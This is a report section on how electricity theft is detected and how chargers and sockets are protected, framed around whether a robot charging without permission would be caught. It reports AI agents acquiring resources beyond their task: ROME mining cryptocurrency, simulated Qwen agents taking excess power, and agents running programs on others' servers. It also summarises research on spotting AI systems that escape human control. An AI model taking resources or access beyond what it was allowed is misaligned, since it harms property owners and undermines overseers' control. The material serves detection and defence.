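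Many mines are much smaller than these totals suggest. The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) describes two operations that police accuse of taking power worth 60,000 ringgit in total. The problem extends beyond Malaysia. Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (Malaysiakini, 2026) says that illegal mines in the region fund organised crime and strain national grids.

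When a power company finds a Bitcoin mine running on stolen electricity, the operators do not always bear the cost. *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB* (Yahya, 2026) reports on a landlord facing claims from Malaysia's national power company for hundreds of thousands of ringgit over Bitcoin mining in a rented house. A machine working on someone else's property could likewise leave that person with a bill for electricity they never used.

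People decide where a mining computer gets its power. They rent the building, arrange the connection and collect the money. These cases therefore belong to the category, among the four causes described at the start of this report, of machines that take power because somebody told them to. ROME, the software agent that apparently mined cryptocurrency during its training, was different because nobody is known to have asked it to do so.

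A robot lacks most of the motives behind ordinary electricity theft. It has no household budget, no grudge against the power company and no local politician to protect it. It could still develop a habit of taking electricity without asking if its developer trained it where every socket was free to use. Some deterrents also don't work on a robot, because it does not fear prison or its neighbours' disapproval.

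A delivery robot's deployer may share several of the human motives. A delivery company wants to cut its costs and keep up with competitors, as Sánchez did at his mill, and an unreliable supply could tempt it to charge its robots wherever there is power. But saving on electricity matters much less to it than to a miner. The 71 mining machines in Johor would use as much electricity in a day as full charges for about 4,500 delivery robots. The company would probably gain more by using other people's sockets to avoid long trips back to the depot or the expense of installing its own chargers.

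## How is stolen electricity detected, and would the methods notice a robot?

Power companies mostly detect theft by looking for electricity that they delivered but nobody paid for. They also check meters for tampering or unusual use, and inspect sites in person. A delivery robot plugged into a shop's outdoor outlet would be hard to detect in these ways, because the electricity it takes is billed to the shop.

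### The energy balance

An energy balance compares the electricity sent into part of a network with what the meters there record. Some of the difference is technical loss, the heat lost in wires and transformers, so the company subtracts an estimate of it:

non-technical loss = energy delivered − energy metered − technical loss

Suppose a transformer delivers 10,000 kWh in a week, about what 50 American homes use. The customers' meters add up to 9,300 kWh, and engineers estimate the technical loss at 500 kWh, give or take 100. That leaves about 200 kWh unexplained, with a range of 100 to 300.

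A robot that took 1 kWh from an unmetered wire would raise the unexplained amount from 200 to 201 kWh, a change one-hundredth the size of the error margin. If it took the same energy from the shop's socket, the transformer would deliver 10,001 kWh and the meters would record 9,301, so the difference would still be 700.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the technical loss, which companies usually calculate rather than measure. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a study of hidden AI computing, Parshall (2026) gathers evidence on how small a theft a balance can detect. Most of this evidence is in appendices that Parshall says AI wrote, so the figures from them here are second-hand.

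Heat loss rises with the square of the current. A wire that carries 10 amps for half an hour and nothing for the next loses twice as much energy as one that carries a steady 5 amps for the hour. Both deliver the same energy, so hourly meter readings are the same for both. In a test using data from 100 British smart meters, losses calculated from half-hourly readings were 9% to 24% too low. At the transformer above, an error of that size would make 45 to 120 kWh of ordinary heat loss look like theft.

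British half-hourly meters are generally accurate to within 1%, so their errors could also total up to 93 kWh here if they were all in the same direction.

A company can avoid constant errors by looking for a sudden jump in the amount of unexplained electricity. On Caltech's campus in California, Parshall found background noise of 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts in the balance, so a 26-kilowatt load switching on would stand out even during the day. A delivery robot that takes a full 1.26 kWh charge in an hour draws about 1.3 kilowatts, well below the noise.

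Smaller networks allow finer measurement. On one real feeder, a more elaborate method could identify thefts of about 400 watts. On a small network of 525 homes in Haiti, researchers imitated theft by removing some meters from the data, and could reliably detect 40 missing watts out of 2,500. A robot charging from an unmetered wire might be noticeable on such a network. But the Haitian network was unusually well suited to detecting theft, because its total load was tiny and its meters took readings at the same time.

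### Check meters and the search for the building

An energy balance can show that electricity is missing from an area, but not who took it. To narrow the search, companies install check meters on their own lines and transformers and compare the readings with those from customers' meters downstream.

BC Hydro, the power company in British Columbia, Canada, built a system of this kind when cannabis growers were stealing about 850 million kWh a year. By December 2015 it had 9,116 measuring points, about six for each feeder line. An average feeder had around 1,300 customer meters, so the system could narrow a theft down to a section of line, but investigators still had to find the building.

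BC Hydro cut theft by more than 80%. Theft had been falling since 2012, at first mostly because of smart meters and analysis of meter and transformer data. The feeder balance came into use only in 2015, so it contributed little to the early reduction. The growers were much easier to find than a robot would be, because the lighting at a typical site drew 20 to 32 kilowatts, at least 15 times as much as the charging robot.

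More check meters would locate theft more precisely, but they cost money. BC Hydro first planned to install 30,000 and settled for about 9,000 measuring points, mostly on devices it already had. *EnThM* (2026) describes high costs as the practical obstacle to a recent "double metering" design for catching theft in real time.

The company also needs an accurate record of which customers each line supplies. *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues, 2017) points out that networks change quickly in many of the countries with the most theft. If the records place a customer under the wrong transformer, the transformer that actually supplies the customer seems to lose electricity, and the other seems to deliver more than it received.

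Companies therefore tolerate some unexplained loss. China's State Grid reportedly treats a monthly loss of up to 7% at a transformer as normal. If the transformer in the example normally lost 3%, thieves would have to take about 400 kWh a week from unmetered wires to push the loss above 7%, enough to fully charge the delivery robot more than 300 times.

### Alarms, inspectors and neighbours

Smart meters send a tamper alarm when somebody may have interfered with them. CenterPoint, a power company in Texas, uses these alarms and other data to investigate about 3,000 possible thefts a month, and says that 50% to 60% of its field visits confirm a theft. Malaysia's national power company found 5,133 thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025, with the yearly number rising from 379 to 1,900. A robot using a wall socket doesn't touch the meter, so it would not set off a tamper alarm.

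People have often been a better source of leads than data analysis. In 2013, according to Parshall, five British energy suppliers got 26% of their theft leads from meter readers, 21% from the firms that install and maintain meters, 24% from tip-offs, police and other sources, and 8% from data analysis. Smart meters were still uncommon in Britain then, so the share from data analysis has probably grown.

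Neighbours sometimes notice the effects of theft without knowing the cause. In the Russian city of Makhachkala, residents of an apartment block complained about voltage surges, and investigators found 620 cryptocurrency mining machines in the underground garage. Elsewhere in the region, engineers tested for hidden mining machines by cutting off the internet in two villages. Demand for electricity fell by 3.2 megawatts, equivalent to about 900 machines.

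A robot charging at a wall on the pavement is easier to see than a cryptocurrency mine in a garage, so a shopkeeper, cleaner or passer-by could notice it long before the power company did. But they would also have to suspect that the robot had no permission to charge there, and they would have little reason to.

### Machine learning on consumption records

The simplest computer checks use fixed rules. An electricity cooperative in Kentucky examines accounts that use less than half, or more than one and a half times, what they used in the same period a year earlier. Machine learning instead uses past cases to find which combinations of facts tend to go with theft.

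*Neighborhood Features Help Detecting Non-Technical Losses in Big Data Sets* (2016) describes a typical set of inputs. The researchers had data on 700,000 customers, including 32 million meter readings and the results of 400,000 inspections. For each customer, they gave the model the average daily consumption over the previous 12 months, the type of customer and the voltage of the connection. They also added the share of customers in the area that the company had inspected and the share of those inspections that had found a non-technical loss. All four learning methods they tried worked significantly better with the extra facts than with consumption alone.

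To train a model like this, researchers start with customers who have already been inspected and label each one "loss found" or "no loss found". The learning program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The company then uses the model to score everyone else and sends inspectors to the customers with the highest scores. The results of these visits can become labels for the next round of training.

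### Why benchmark scores are higher than field results

Such models can look almost perfect on test data. *Electricity Theft Detection from Electricity and Gas Measurements Using Machine Learning* (Alfaverh, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy above 95%, with near-perfect results for businesses and weaker ones for homes. Results from real inspections vary much more. The table combines companies' figures with those Parshall collected.

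| Checks | Share that found something |
|---|---|
| Endesa (Spain), inspections targeted with AI | about 50% |
| Endesa, inspections in 2024 | about 17% |
| Endesa, inspections after tip-offs | about 20% |
| HEDNO (Greece), large consumers in tourist areas | at least 17% |
| CenterPoint (Texas), field visits | 50% to 60% |
| BC Hydro, leads from its analysis software | over 80%, including errors in company data |

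These figures are not fully comparable. The 80% comes from the firm that sold BC Hydro the software, and it counts a mistake in the company's own records as a success. The 50% for Spain is a claim by the power company itself, Endesa, which says this was double its success rate in 2017, when it began using AI. The 17% is the 71,000 frauds that Endesa (2025) reported for 2024, divided by the roughly 428,000 inspections in Parshall's appendix. The 50% may cover only inspections that AI selected. If so, using AI to choose whom to inspect helps a good deal, but half of those visits still find nothing.

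Many benchmarks use synthetic thefts, which researchers make by altering honest customers' readings, for example by reducing them all by a fixed proportion. A model can learn to recognise such a regular change without learning what real theft looks like. The dataset that Alfaverh and colleagues used has about 560,000 hourly records, but from only sixteen types of building, such as hospitals, hotels and small offices. Each hour of an altered day also counts as a separate theft. Unless researchers keep those hours together when they split the data, a model can be trained on part of a day and tested on the rest.

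Models also do worse on real thefts than on synthetic ones. In the studies that Alfaverh and colleagues reviewed, the best accuracy on synthetic thefts was 97.7%. A typical result on real thefts was about 85%, but on a different measure, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of thefts caught.

Real data has a different problem, because companies do not inspect customers at random. Glauner and colleagues studied a Brazilian company that had inspected only 620,000 of its 3.6 million customers. They trained a model to tell inspected customers from the others using six details, including location and type of meter. On their scale, guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. If the company had chosen customers at random, the model would have done no better than guessing, but it scored 0.22 from location alone and 0.27 from all six details. Other researchers had proposed 0.2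 as the point where such bias becomes a concern, so the bias was moderate overall, but it was stronger in some local areas.

A model trained on these inspections learns most about the places inspectors already visited. If it also uses the share of neighbours inspected, it may keep sending inspectors back to the same streets. More inspections of the same kind would not help, and Glauner and colleagues argue that a smaller but more representative sample would be better.

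Some inspection records label customers wrongly. *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that customers may bribe or threaten an inspector, inspectors miss some frauds, and processing errors can label an honest customer as a thief. A model trained on these records will repeat some of their mistakes.

### When most alarms are wrong

Theft is uncommon among the customers of most well-run companies, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 customers are stealing, and its detector catches 90% of the thieves but wrongly flags 5% of the honest customers. It would flag 900 thieves and 4,950 honest customers.

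It catches 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 thieves and flags 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950 honest customers. That makes 5,850 alarms, and the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is:

900 / 5,850 = 15%

So about 17 of every 20 flagged customers are honest. The same detector's precision depends heavily on how common theft is, as the table shows.

| Share of customers stealing | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
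|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 18.8% | 16,920 | 4,060 | 81% |

The last row uses the proportion of thefts and other anomalies in the test data of *Towards Intelligent Energy Security* (2026). A detector with 81% precision on data with that proportion would have only 15% precision if the same detector were used at a company where one customer in a hundred steals.

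Accuracy, the share of all customers a model classifies correctly, is even less informative. *Towards Intelligent Energy Security* warns against relying on it when thefts are rare. In the 1% example, a program that classified every customer as honest would be 99% accurate but detect no thefts. Glauner and colleagues cite an earlier model, trained on about 22,000 customers, that was 87% accurate but found only 29% of the cases it was meant to find.

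The company can make its detector stricter. If the detector flagged only 0.5% of honest customers but still caught 900 thieves, its precision would rise to 65%. But a stricter detector usually misses more thieves, and if it caught only 500, precision would be about 50%. The best setting depends on what an inspection costs, how much a typical thief takes, and how much harm a false accusation does.

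### False suspicion and private data

For more than a decade, SMUD, the public power company in Sacramento, California, searched meter data across the city for homes that used a lot of electricity and reported them to the police as possible cannabis farms. According to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025), SMUD sent more than 33,000 tips. That is roughly one for every 20 of its about 650,000 customers, although some homes may have been reported more than once.

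High electricity use is weak evidence of a crime. SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain it. AsAmNews' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025) reports that one man whom police targeted used a lot of power because of medical equipment. It also reports text messages in which SMUD officials remarked that some high-use households were Asian. SMUD lowered its threshold for suspicion from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, which would have flagged many more ordinary homes.

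According to EFF, a digital rights group that represented those who brought the case, a judge ruled in November 2025 that the programme broke a state privacy law, which bars power companies from disclosing customers' usage except in narrow circumstances. The Sacramento County Superior Court (2026) granted some of their requests, denied others, and issued its judgment in January. The case concerned sharing data with the police, so the ruling does not stop a power company from checking its own meters for theft.

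Finding a robot would require even more detailed data. Unlike a monthly total, readings every few minutes can reveal when people get up, go out and go to bed. It would be hard to justify recording that for everyone in a city to catch a robot taking 18 cents' worth of electricity.

### A robot at somebody else's socket

The electricity the robot took would at least appear in the shop's meter records. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record use every hour or every 15 minutes. If the shop normally drew half a kilowatt at night, a robot charging at 1.3 kilowatts would more than triple the reading for that hour. The owner could see this in the data, but a heater that a cleaner left on would look much the same.

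The company's automatic checks would probably miss a robot charging at the shop. Suppose the shop uses 50 kWh a day. One full charge adds 2.5% to that day's total and less than 0.1% to the month's. To trigger the Kentucky cooperative's rule, robots would have to take about 20 full charges from the shop every day. A delivery robot also moves around, so any power it did take from strangers might be spread over many customers' records. A model that looks at each customer's average use over a year would have almost no signal to detect.

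The base-rate problem would also be far worse. If a robot had charged at one of 100,000 premises, a detector with the error rates above would raise about 5,000 false alarms and have a 90% chance of flagging the right address. The real chance would probably be lower, because the detector would have been trained to find meter tampering, not a single robot charge.

A large amount of AI computing is much easier to find than a robot. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, with its cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock. Its daily electricity use equals nearly 500 full charges of the delivery robot. A cluster like that stands out on its own meter because few businesses use so much power so steadily. If it runs behind the meter of a much larger business, the grid data may not reveal it, and somebody has to visit the site to find it.

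For those cases, Parshall calculates how many random inspections a government would need. If a secret project had about 130 such clusters among 235,000 possible sites, fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. The calculation depends on the clusters staying in place and on inspectors recognising them. A robot that charged for an hour a day at the same shop would be there for only one in 24 visits made at random times.

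### Measuring at the socket and inside the robot

The robot's 1 kWh fell within the error margin because the transformer supplied 10,000 kWh. At an outside socket that normally supplies nothing, the same 1 kWh would be the whole reading. With a meter on that socket, the owner could learn within minutes that something had started charging. The meter would not identify the machine or show whether it had permission, but the owner would know when and where to look.

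A deployer could also apply the energy balance to the robot itself:

unexplained charge = energy at the end − energy at the start + energy used − energy from permitted chargers

Suppose the robot leaves the depot with 1.26 kWh in its battery, uses 1.5 kWh during the day and returns with 0.3 kWh, without visiting a permitted charger. The unexplained charge is 0.3 − 1.26 + 1.5 = 0.54 kWh. Even if the battery readings were wrong by 0.1 kWh in total, the robot must have taken power from somewhere other than a permitted charger. Some robots already record the necessary quantities. The Butter-Bench robot, for example, logged its voltage and current while failing to dock.

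The charge log shows when the battery gained energy, and a location log shows where the robot was then. Together they could identify the street and perhaps the building. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres, so it may not distinguish the shop's socket from its neighbour's. The deployer would also need a list of the places where the robot is allowed to charge, because neither log records whether it had permission.

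No published trial seems to have tested these methods on robots taking power without permission, so the arithmetic is the only support for them. The deployer also keeps the logs, and has little reason to check them if the extra charges save it money or time. The logs would be more useful if the battery's own electronics wrote them and the AI model could not change them, just as the firewall that exposed ROME's mining was separate from the model. Location logs also raise a privacy problem, since a delivery robot's route reveals its customers' addresses.

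### Looking for AI systems outside human control

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, ask how outsiders might notice an AI system that has escaped human control. They reviewed research and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and investigation using public information. They consider software agents rather than robots. In one of their two scenarios, an agent gathers computing power, money, energy or other resources for itself. In the other, an agent that an organisation has deployed with wide access goes beyond what its operators intended.

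They list 12 traces that an observer might look for and rate each by how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would help. The table shows four that relate to resource use.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outside connections or copies of the system | low, but high with regulators' access | high |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | medium | high |
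| Doing far more than the task requires | high | high |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | medium | low |

The ratings are working judgements, and nobody had tested them on a real case when the study came out in June 2026. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents ran programs on other companies' servers, so researchers now have a well-documented case on which to test the ratings.

The most direct evidence of resource use is the hardest for outsiders to see. Cloud companies hold the billing records and usage logs, and AI developers know how much computing each of their agents was supposed to get. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public information can give early warnings, but that regulators would need access to private records to detect the most serious cases. The robot's most useful records likewise belong to its deployer.

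Several interviewees thought the third trace in the table was among the most reliable. A human intruder has limited time and usually does no more than necessary, while an agent may do far more than it needs to. The simulated Qwen agents that took far more power than they could use are an extreme example, but a delivery robot with a full battery would not show this sign.

Methods for tracking human intruders rely on assumptions that may fail for AI. Investigators can often guess what a criminal or a foreign government wants from its history, finances or politics, but an agent that has escaped its original setting provides far fewer clues. Investigators of human intrusions mainly ask who was responsible, but with an AI system they first have to establish what happened, since the same activity could come from a misaligned model, a person controlling the model, normal operation in unusual conditions,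 or a publicity stunt. Someone who finds a robot plugged into a shop's wall would have similar trouble telling which explanation is correct.

Bollinger and colleagues also stress a difference in speed, because an agent might acquire resources faster than human analysts could respond. Speed matters less for electricity, because a robot's hardware limits how fast its battery charges, however quickly the model makes decisions. This leaves most of an hour for a person or a metered socket to detect the charging.

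The specialists disagreed about how far to abandon the comparison with people. One investigator called the comparison "more restrictive than helpful". A software engineer argued nearly the opposite, saying that agents increasingly use the same devices and accounts as people, so security teams should watch them in the same way rather than search for signs peculiar to AI. The engineer's approach is probably better for the robot at the socket. The shopkeeper needs to know whether anyone permitted the charge, and can find that out without knowing whether a person or a model decided to plug in.

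## How are chargers, batteries and other unattended equipment protected?

Unattended equipment means chargers, sockets, batteries and similar assets spread over many sites with no guard. A public car charger supplies no power until its operator approves a user, whereas an ordinary wall socket powers anything plugged into it unless somebody has locked it or switched it off.

The owner of an open socket has to notice a theft and then work out who was responsible. A closed source avoids most of that trouble because it would give no power to a delivery robot without an account, whether the robot plugged in under orders, by mistake or because it needed the energy to finish its round.

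### How petrol stations closed their pumps

Many American petrol stations used to let drivers fill up before paying, and some drivers left without paying. Stations now require prepayment at many of these pumps. *Gasoline Drive-Offs* (Meini and Clarke, 2012) reports that losses at convenience stores, which sell most of the country's petrol, fell from $300 million in 2005 to $89 million in 2009. Stores also installed better cameras in those years, so the national totals don't show how much of the fall came from prepayment.

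Kansas City, Missouri, offers a clearer test because the city made prepayment compulsory at every gas station at once. Police figures in CSP Daily News' *Driveoffs Way Down* show more than 1,100 drive-offs in 2005 and 24 in the 13 months after the rule took effect. Twenty of those 24 were estimated by a police division that had not kept count, but even if the estimate was several times too low, the fall was very large.

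The table adds two results from Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Gasoline Drive-Offs*.

| Measure | Reported change in drive-offs |
|---|---|
| Prepayment at all Kansas City stations | down about 98% |
| Prepayment only at one chain's riskiest pumps and times | down 50% in a year |
| A card linked to the driver's licence, with payment afterwards | down 95% |

The card in the last row switches on the pump but can't be used to pay. Customers get one by showing a driving licence. If somebody drives off without paying, the store cancels the card and gives the licence number to the police. Convenience Store News' *QuikTrip Takes Stand Against Drive-Offs* describes a similar card that virtually ended theft at two badly hit stations in Tulsa. The two reports may describe the same scheme, so they are not necessarily independent.

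Identifying drivers seems to have worked nearly as well as making them pay first. This suggests that making robots traceable to their deployers could deter much unauthorized charging, even at sockets with no means of payment. But identification deters drivers because they worry about the police, so it would work for robots only if their deployers worried about the police too.

These figures come mostly from companies and police, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that few of the measures have had a thorough evaluation. A station that acts after an unusually bad year would probably see some improvement anyway. That could explain part of a 50% fall, but hardly one of 95% or more.

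Retailers resisted prepayment despite these results, because customers who pay first are less likely to come into the shop and buy food. One Kansas City owner said he had lost at least half his cash customers, while another said his business had grown by about 20%. Irish retailers worry about losing customers to nearby stations, and ShelfLife's *CSNA unveils fuel drive off survey findings* says prepayment may work only if every station nearby adopts it. A citywide rule deals with that problem by covering competing stations in the city too.

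Threatening signs are cheaper but have achieved much less. In West Yorkshire, England, fuel stations put up posters asking people to report fuel thieves, but many people were reluctant to call the police. A notice marking a socket as "private" might work better on a robot that had only misjudged what it was allowed to use.

### How a car charger approves a vehicle

Drivers usually identify themselves to a public charger with a card or an app. ISO 15118, an international standard, lets the car do this instead through a feature called Plug and Charge. The driver first signs a contract with a charging provider. The provider issues a contract certificate, a digital document that names the account and contains a public key. The car stores this certificate and the matching private key, which it has to keep secret.

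CharIN's *Interoperability Guide* (2023), from an industry association for vehicle charging, sets out what happens next:

1. The driver plugs in, and the charger sends the car its own certificate. The car checks that an authority it trusts stands behind the certificate, and the two set up an encrypted connection.
2. The car sends its contract certificate.
3. The charger replies with a challenge, a piece of data for the car to sign with its private key. The charger checks the signature against the public key in the certificate.
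4. The charger's operator asks the provider whether the account may pay, or looks the account up on a list the provider has already approved.
5. If the answer is yes, the charger turns on the power.

The third step shows that the car holds the private key without revealing it. Carroll, Redington and colleagues (2023), in *Inventory of Public Key Cryptography in US Electric Vehicle Charging*, write the general method as two functions:

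signature = sign(private key, hash(challenge))

verify(public key, hash(challenge), signature) = 1

The hash turns the challenge into a short, fixed-length value. The second function gives 1 only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the challenge. Otherwise it gives 0, and the charger should refuse.

These steps identify the account that will pay, but they don't establish who is driving or whether the driver should be there. The guide treats the vehicle's owner, its user and the paying customer as separate roles, which may belong to three different people.

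The older version of the standard allows some charging sessions without encryption. According to Carroll and colleagues, the newer version does not allow this and also requires the car to prove its identity when the connection starts. Other weaknesses come from how companies set up the system. SwRI, an American research institute that has examined Plug and Charge, says early secure communication methods are often misconfigured or rely on shortcuts. A charger with no internet connection may also be unable to check whether the provider has cancelled a certificate.

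Carroll and colleagues warn that an attacker with a large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures and impersonate a vehicle or a charger. They list power cuts, fires and damaged equipment among the possible results. Replacing a wall socket with a networked charger makes theft harder but introduces software that can be attacked.

Plug and Charge is also far from universal. The European Union has required new or upgraded public chargers to support the older version of ISO 15118 since January 2026, and the newer version is due to become compulsory for both public and private chargers in January 2027. In *Clarifying ISO 15118 Implementation under AFIR* (2026), CharIN asks for a one-year delay because fully compliant chargers are not yet available at scale and the tests for the security features are unfinished. Even after the newer version becomes compulsory, operators won't have to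 offer automatic payment, because the rules for such services apply only where an operator provides them, according to the official German datasheet *Technische Anforderungen an Betreiber von Ladeinfrastruktur gemäß AFIR* (Nationale Leitstelle, 2026). In the United States, the Joint Office of Energy and Transportation (2024) announced a common framework for all public networks, with testing to start in 2025.

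### Could a robot use the same system?

CharIN's guide does not restrict the type of electric vehicle, and its examples range from buses to motorcycles. A delivery robot might therefore qualify in principle, although it would need a compatible plug and the right communication hardware. It would also need an identity and a payer who can answer for it, both of which Plug and Charge provides, and a limit on what it may use.

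The limit matters because a robot with a valid account could still buy power for somebody else, much as outsiders tricked the software agents into spending their owners' resources. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a cap of $1 a day would allow nearly four full charges and limit misuse to $365 a year.

For private sites, the CharIN guide describes a simpler arrangement in which the charger checks the vehicle's account against a local list. This arrangement relies on a fence or gate to keep other vehicles out, so it would suit a deployer's depot much better than a charger on a shop wall facing the pavement. Private chargers without an internet connection may also have trouble keeping their certificates up to date, according to CharIN's 2026 paper.

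Some companies have begun to build systems that let robots make payments. In February 2026 a robot dog called Bits paid a charging station and recharged without human involvement, as Choo reported for DigitalToday. OpenMind, which makes robot software, ran the test with Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar. BlockEden.xyz's *When Robots Pay Robots* (2026), a blog post by a company in the same business, says that OpenMind's software turned a reading of 12% battery into an instruction to buy electricity, and that the dog had a verifiable identity that let the station check which machine it was dealing with.

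According to Circle (2026), the robot's software signs an authorisation. Circle then checks the signature, deducts the payment from the robot's balance and confirms it to the seller, who can then release the electricity. Circle later settles thousands of these payments together, which allows transfers as small as a millionth of a dollar. If the robot bought 18 cents' worth of electricity with an ordinary card, the fixed fee could be more than the price of the electricity.

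With the payment system described in Circle's *Agent nanopayments*, the robot can spend only what somebody has deposited beforehand. This limits how much it spends, but not where it charges or for whose benefit. The system also lets a machine pay a seller without opening an account. The shopkeeper would get paid, and the robot would lose most of its reason to take the power, since it gained far more by avoiding the trouble of getting permission than by getting free electricity. But if the robot broke the socket or blocked the door, the shopkeeper would still have to find the person responsible, and a digital identity would help only if it led to a name and address.

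Circle's system was running on a trial network when the company described the test in March, but Circle has since put it into live service. Another company, peaq, has shown a delivery robot with its own identity and wallet making a payment, though only in a simulated Seoul, according to Value the Markets' *Autonomous Robots Enter the Blockchain*. Neither scheme is yet a standard that robots and chargers from different makers all support. Circle and OpenMind are working towards one, according to The Paypers' *Circle partners with OpenMind*.

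### Copper thieves

Thieves now mainly steal cables from car chargers, not electricity. They cut the cables off, apparently to sell the copper. Electrify America, the second-largest fast-charging network in the United States, used to lose perhaps one cable every six months. It lost 125 in 2023 and 129 in the first five months of 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Thieves are hitting EV charging stations*.

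The German operator EnBW counted more than 900 cable thefts at over 130 sites in roughly the first nine months of 2025, according to The Driven's *“Ideologically motivated:” Vandalism and theft a growing problem for EV charging stations* (2025). InstaVolt, a British operator, had 218 thefts at 31 sites, according to Auto Express' *Recognise EV chargers as critical infrastructure to stop cable thefts*. Both operators lost about seven cables per site, so thieves either take several at a time or come back. Cumbria Constabulary's *Electric vehicle charging points* reports no cable thefts in that part of north-west England from 2023 to 2025, but cautions that the keyword search used could have missed some.

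The copper in a charging cable is worth far less than the damage done by stealing it. Copper cost about $13,000 a tonne in February 2026, according to the Senate of Canada, so a cable containing, say, 5 kilograms would hold about $65 worth. KEBA's *The Hidden Cost of EV Charging Cable Theft* puts repairs and lost income at more than €10,000 for a single station in some cases. KEBA makes chargers and has an interest in the subject, but a new cable alone typically costs several thousand euros. Because the thieves earn so little, EnBW suspects that hostility to electric cars motivates some of the thefts.

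Telephone and internet networks have the same problem on a larger scale. NCTA, an American trade group for cable companies, counted 18,327 cases of theft and vandalism in 2025, 59% more than the year before. It cites an economist's estimate that these cases cost society between $294 million and $1.47 billion, or roughly $16,000 to $80,000 each. Customers who lose their service bear most of this cost. The FCC, the US communications regulator, says vandals tearing out copper in Washington state left thousands of people unable to call the emergency services. A separate FCC speech mentions hospitals that lost their communications.

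CharIN's *Tackling cable theft at EV charging stations* lists armoured cables, alarms, cameras, serial numbers and rules for scrap dealers as possible remedies. InstaVolt marks its cables with a traceable liquid and pays for patrols, and another British company, Evolt Charging, was still testing an alarm for cut cables in February 2026, according to Energy Saving Trust's *EV charger vandalism*. These measures depend on other people, because somebody has to respond to the alarm and the scrapyard has to look for the mark. USTelecom's *Protecting Critical Communications Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the thefts partly to weak oversight of scrap sales.

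An alarm for cut cables would not detect a robot that charges without permission, because the robot leaves the cable in place. Cancelling the robot's account would be more useful, just as petrol stations cancel the cards of drivers who don't pay. Serial numbers could matter more where robots swap batteries, because a charged pack, like a cable, is worth far more than the energy it supplies. A swapping station could use them to check whether a pack belongs to the robot collecting it.

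### When is a lock worth buying?

Suppose a robot takes 1 kilowatt-hour from a socket every night, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner loses 365 × $0.20 = $73 a year. The table compares this socket with one that a robot uses only once a month. The equipment prices are illustrative, and each measure is assumed to stop all the theft.

| Protection | Cost | Time to recover the cost, nightly theft | Time to recover the cost, monthly theft |
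|---|---|---|---|
| Lockable cover | $30 | 5 months | 12½ years |
| Remote-controlled switch | $60 | 10 months | 25 years |
| Charger that checks accounts | $1,000 | 14 years | over 400 years |

A cheap socket cover is clearly worthwhile for an owner who knows that a robot takes power every night. But few owners have any reason to expect this, since there is no known case of a robot taking power on its own initiative. If it happened every night at one socket in a hundred, the average loss would be 73 cents a year per socket, and a cover would take 41 years to pay for itself.

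A lock also inconveniences the people who are allowed to use the socket. If it takes an employee one minute on each of 250 working days, at $20 an hour, the lock costs about $83 a year, which is more than the nightly thief takes. Petrol retailers objected to prepayment for the same reason. If the socket already has an indoor switch, turning it off at closing time costs almost nothing and may be the best protection.

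Other kinds of harm can justify spending more on protection, and the simplest example is a blocked charger. KEBA says a fast-charging session for a car can easily bring in €50 and takes 30 to 45 minutes. A robot that occupied the charger for an hour while a car was waiting could therefore cost the operator over 200 times as much as the electricity it took. If no car was waiting, the operator would lose only the electricity.

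Fire is less likely but much more expensive. As an invented example, if the chance of a fire were one in a million per charge and the damage $500,000, the expected cost would be 50 cents per charge, two and a half times the price of the electricity. With a charge every night, that adds about $180 a year to the $73 for electricity. The real risk would depend on the battery, the wiring and what stood nearby, so it would make more sense to lock an outlet in a doorway full of cardboard than one on a bare concrete wall.

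The case for protecting backup batteries is stronger. A telephone mast might have a 10 kWh battery that can run it for eight hours in a power cut. A delivery robot that took a full charge from the battery would shorten this by about an hour. The mast would normally recharge the battery from the grid, so nobody would notice unless a power cut came first. People could then be unable to make emergency calls for that hour, which matters far more than the 25 cents' worth of electricity taken.

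In the Canadian province of Alberta, the government also cited safety, rather than lost fuel, when it made prepayment for petrol compulsory. Robberies and fuel thefts had killed five workers there in four years, according to Gateway Gazette's *Prepaying for Gas Protects Workers and Saves Lives*.

Police may not give much help to owners who leave an energy source unsecured. In CTV News' *N.B. police no longer respond to most gas theft reports*, an analyst defends this policy in New Brunswick, arguing that petrol stations could prevent the thefts themselves. Police could say the same to a shopkeeper who leaves a socket unlocked, where the loss would be much smaller.

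### Limits on the robot's side

A developer can also restrict where the robot charges, usually to a dock, so that shopkeepers don't have to pay for locks. Gausium (2026) says all its commercial cleaning robots return to their dock when the battery runs low and resume work afterwards, and each model works only with particular types of dock. Much of this restriction is physical, because a robot that charges through metal contacts cannot use a wall socket.

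This arrangement works only if the dock is where the robot expects it. Ecovacs' *Robot Charging Guide* tells owners of one home robot not to move the station during cleaning. A vacuum cleaner that can't find its dock just stops. A humanoid with hands and an ordinary plug could look for a socket, so its developer would have to replace the physical limit with a software rule, such as a list of approved chargers.

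The deployer can also set a software limit by drawing a boundary on a map and having the robot stay inside it, or charge only there. This depends on an accurate map and a good position reading, so it is a reasonable way to keep a robot on its own site but is poor at allowing one socket and excluding another on the same wall.

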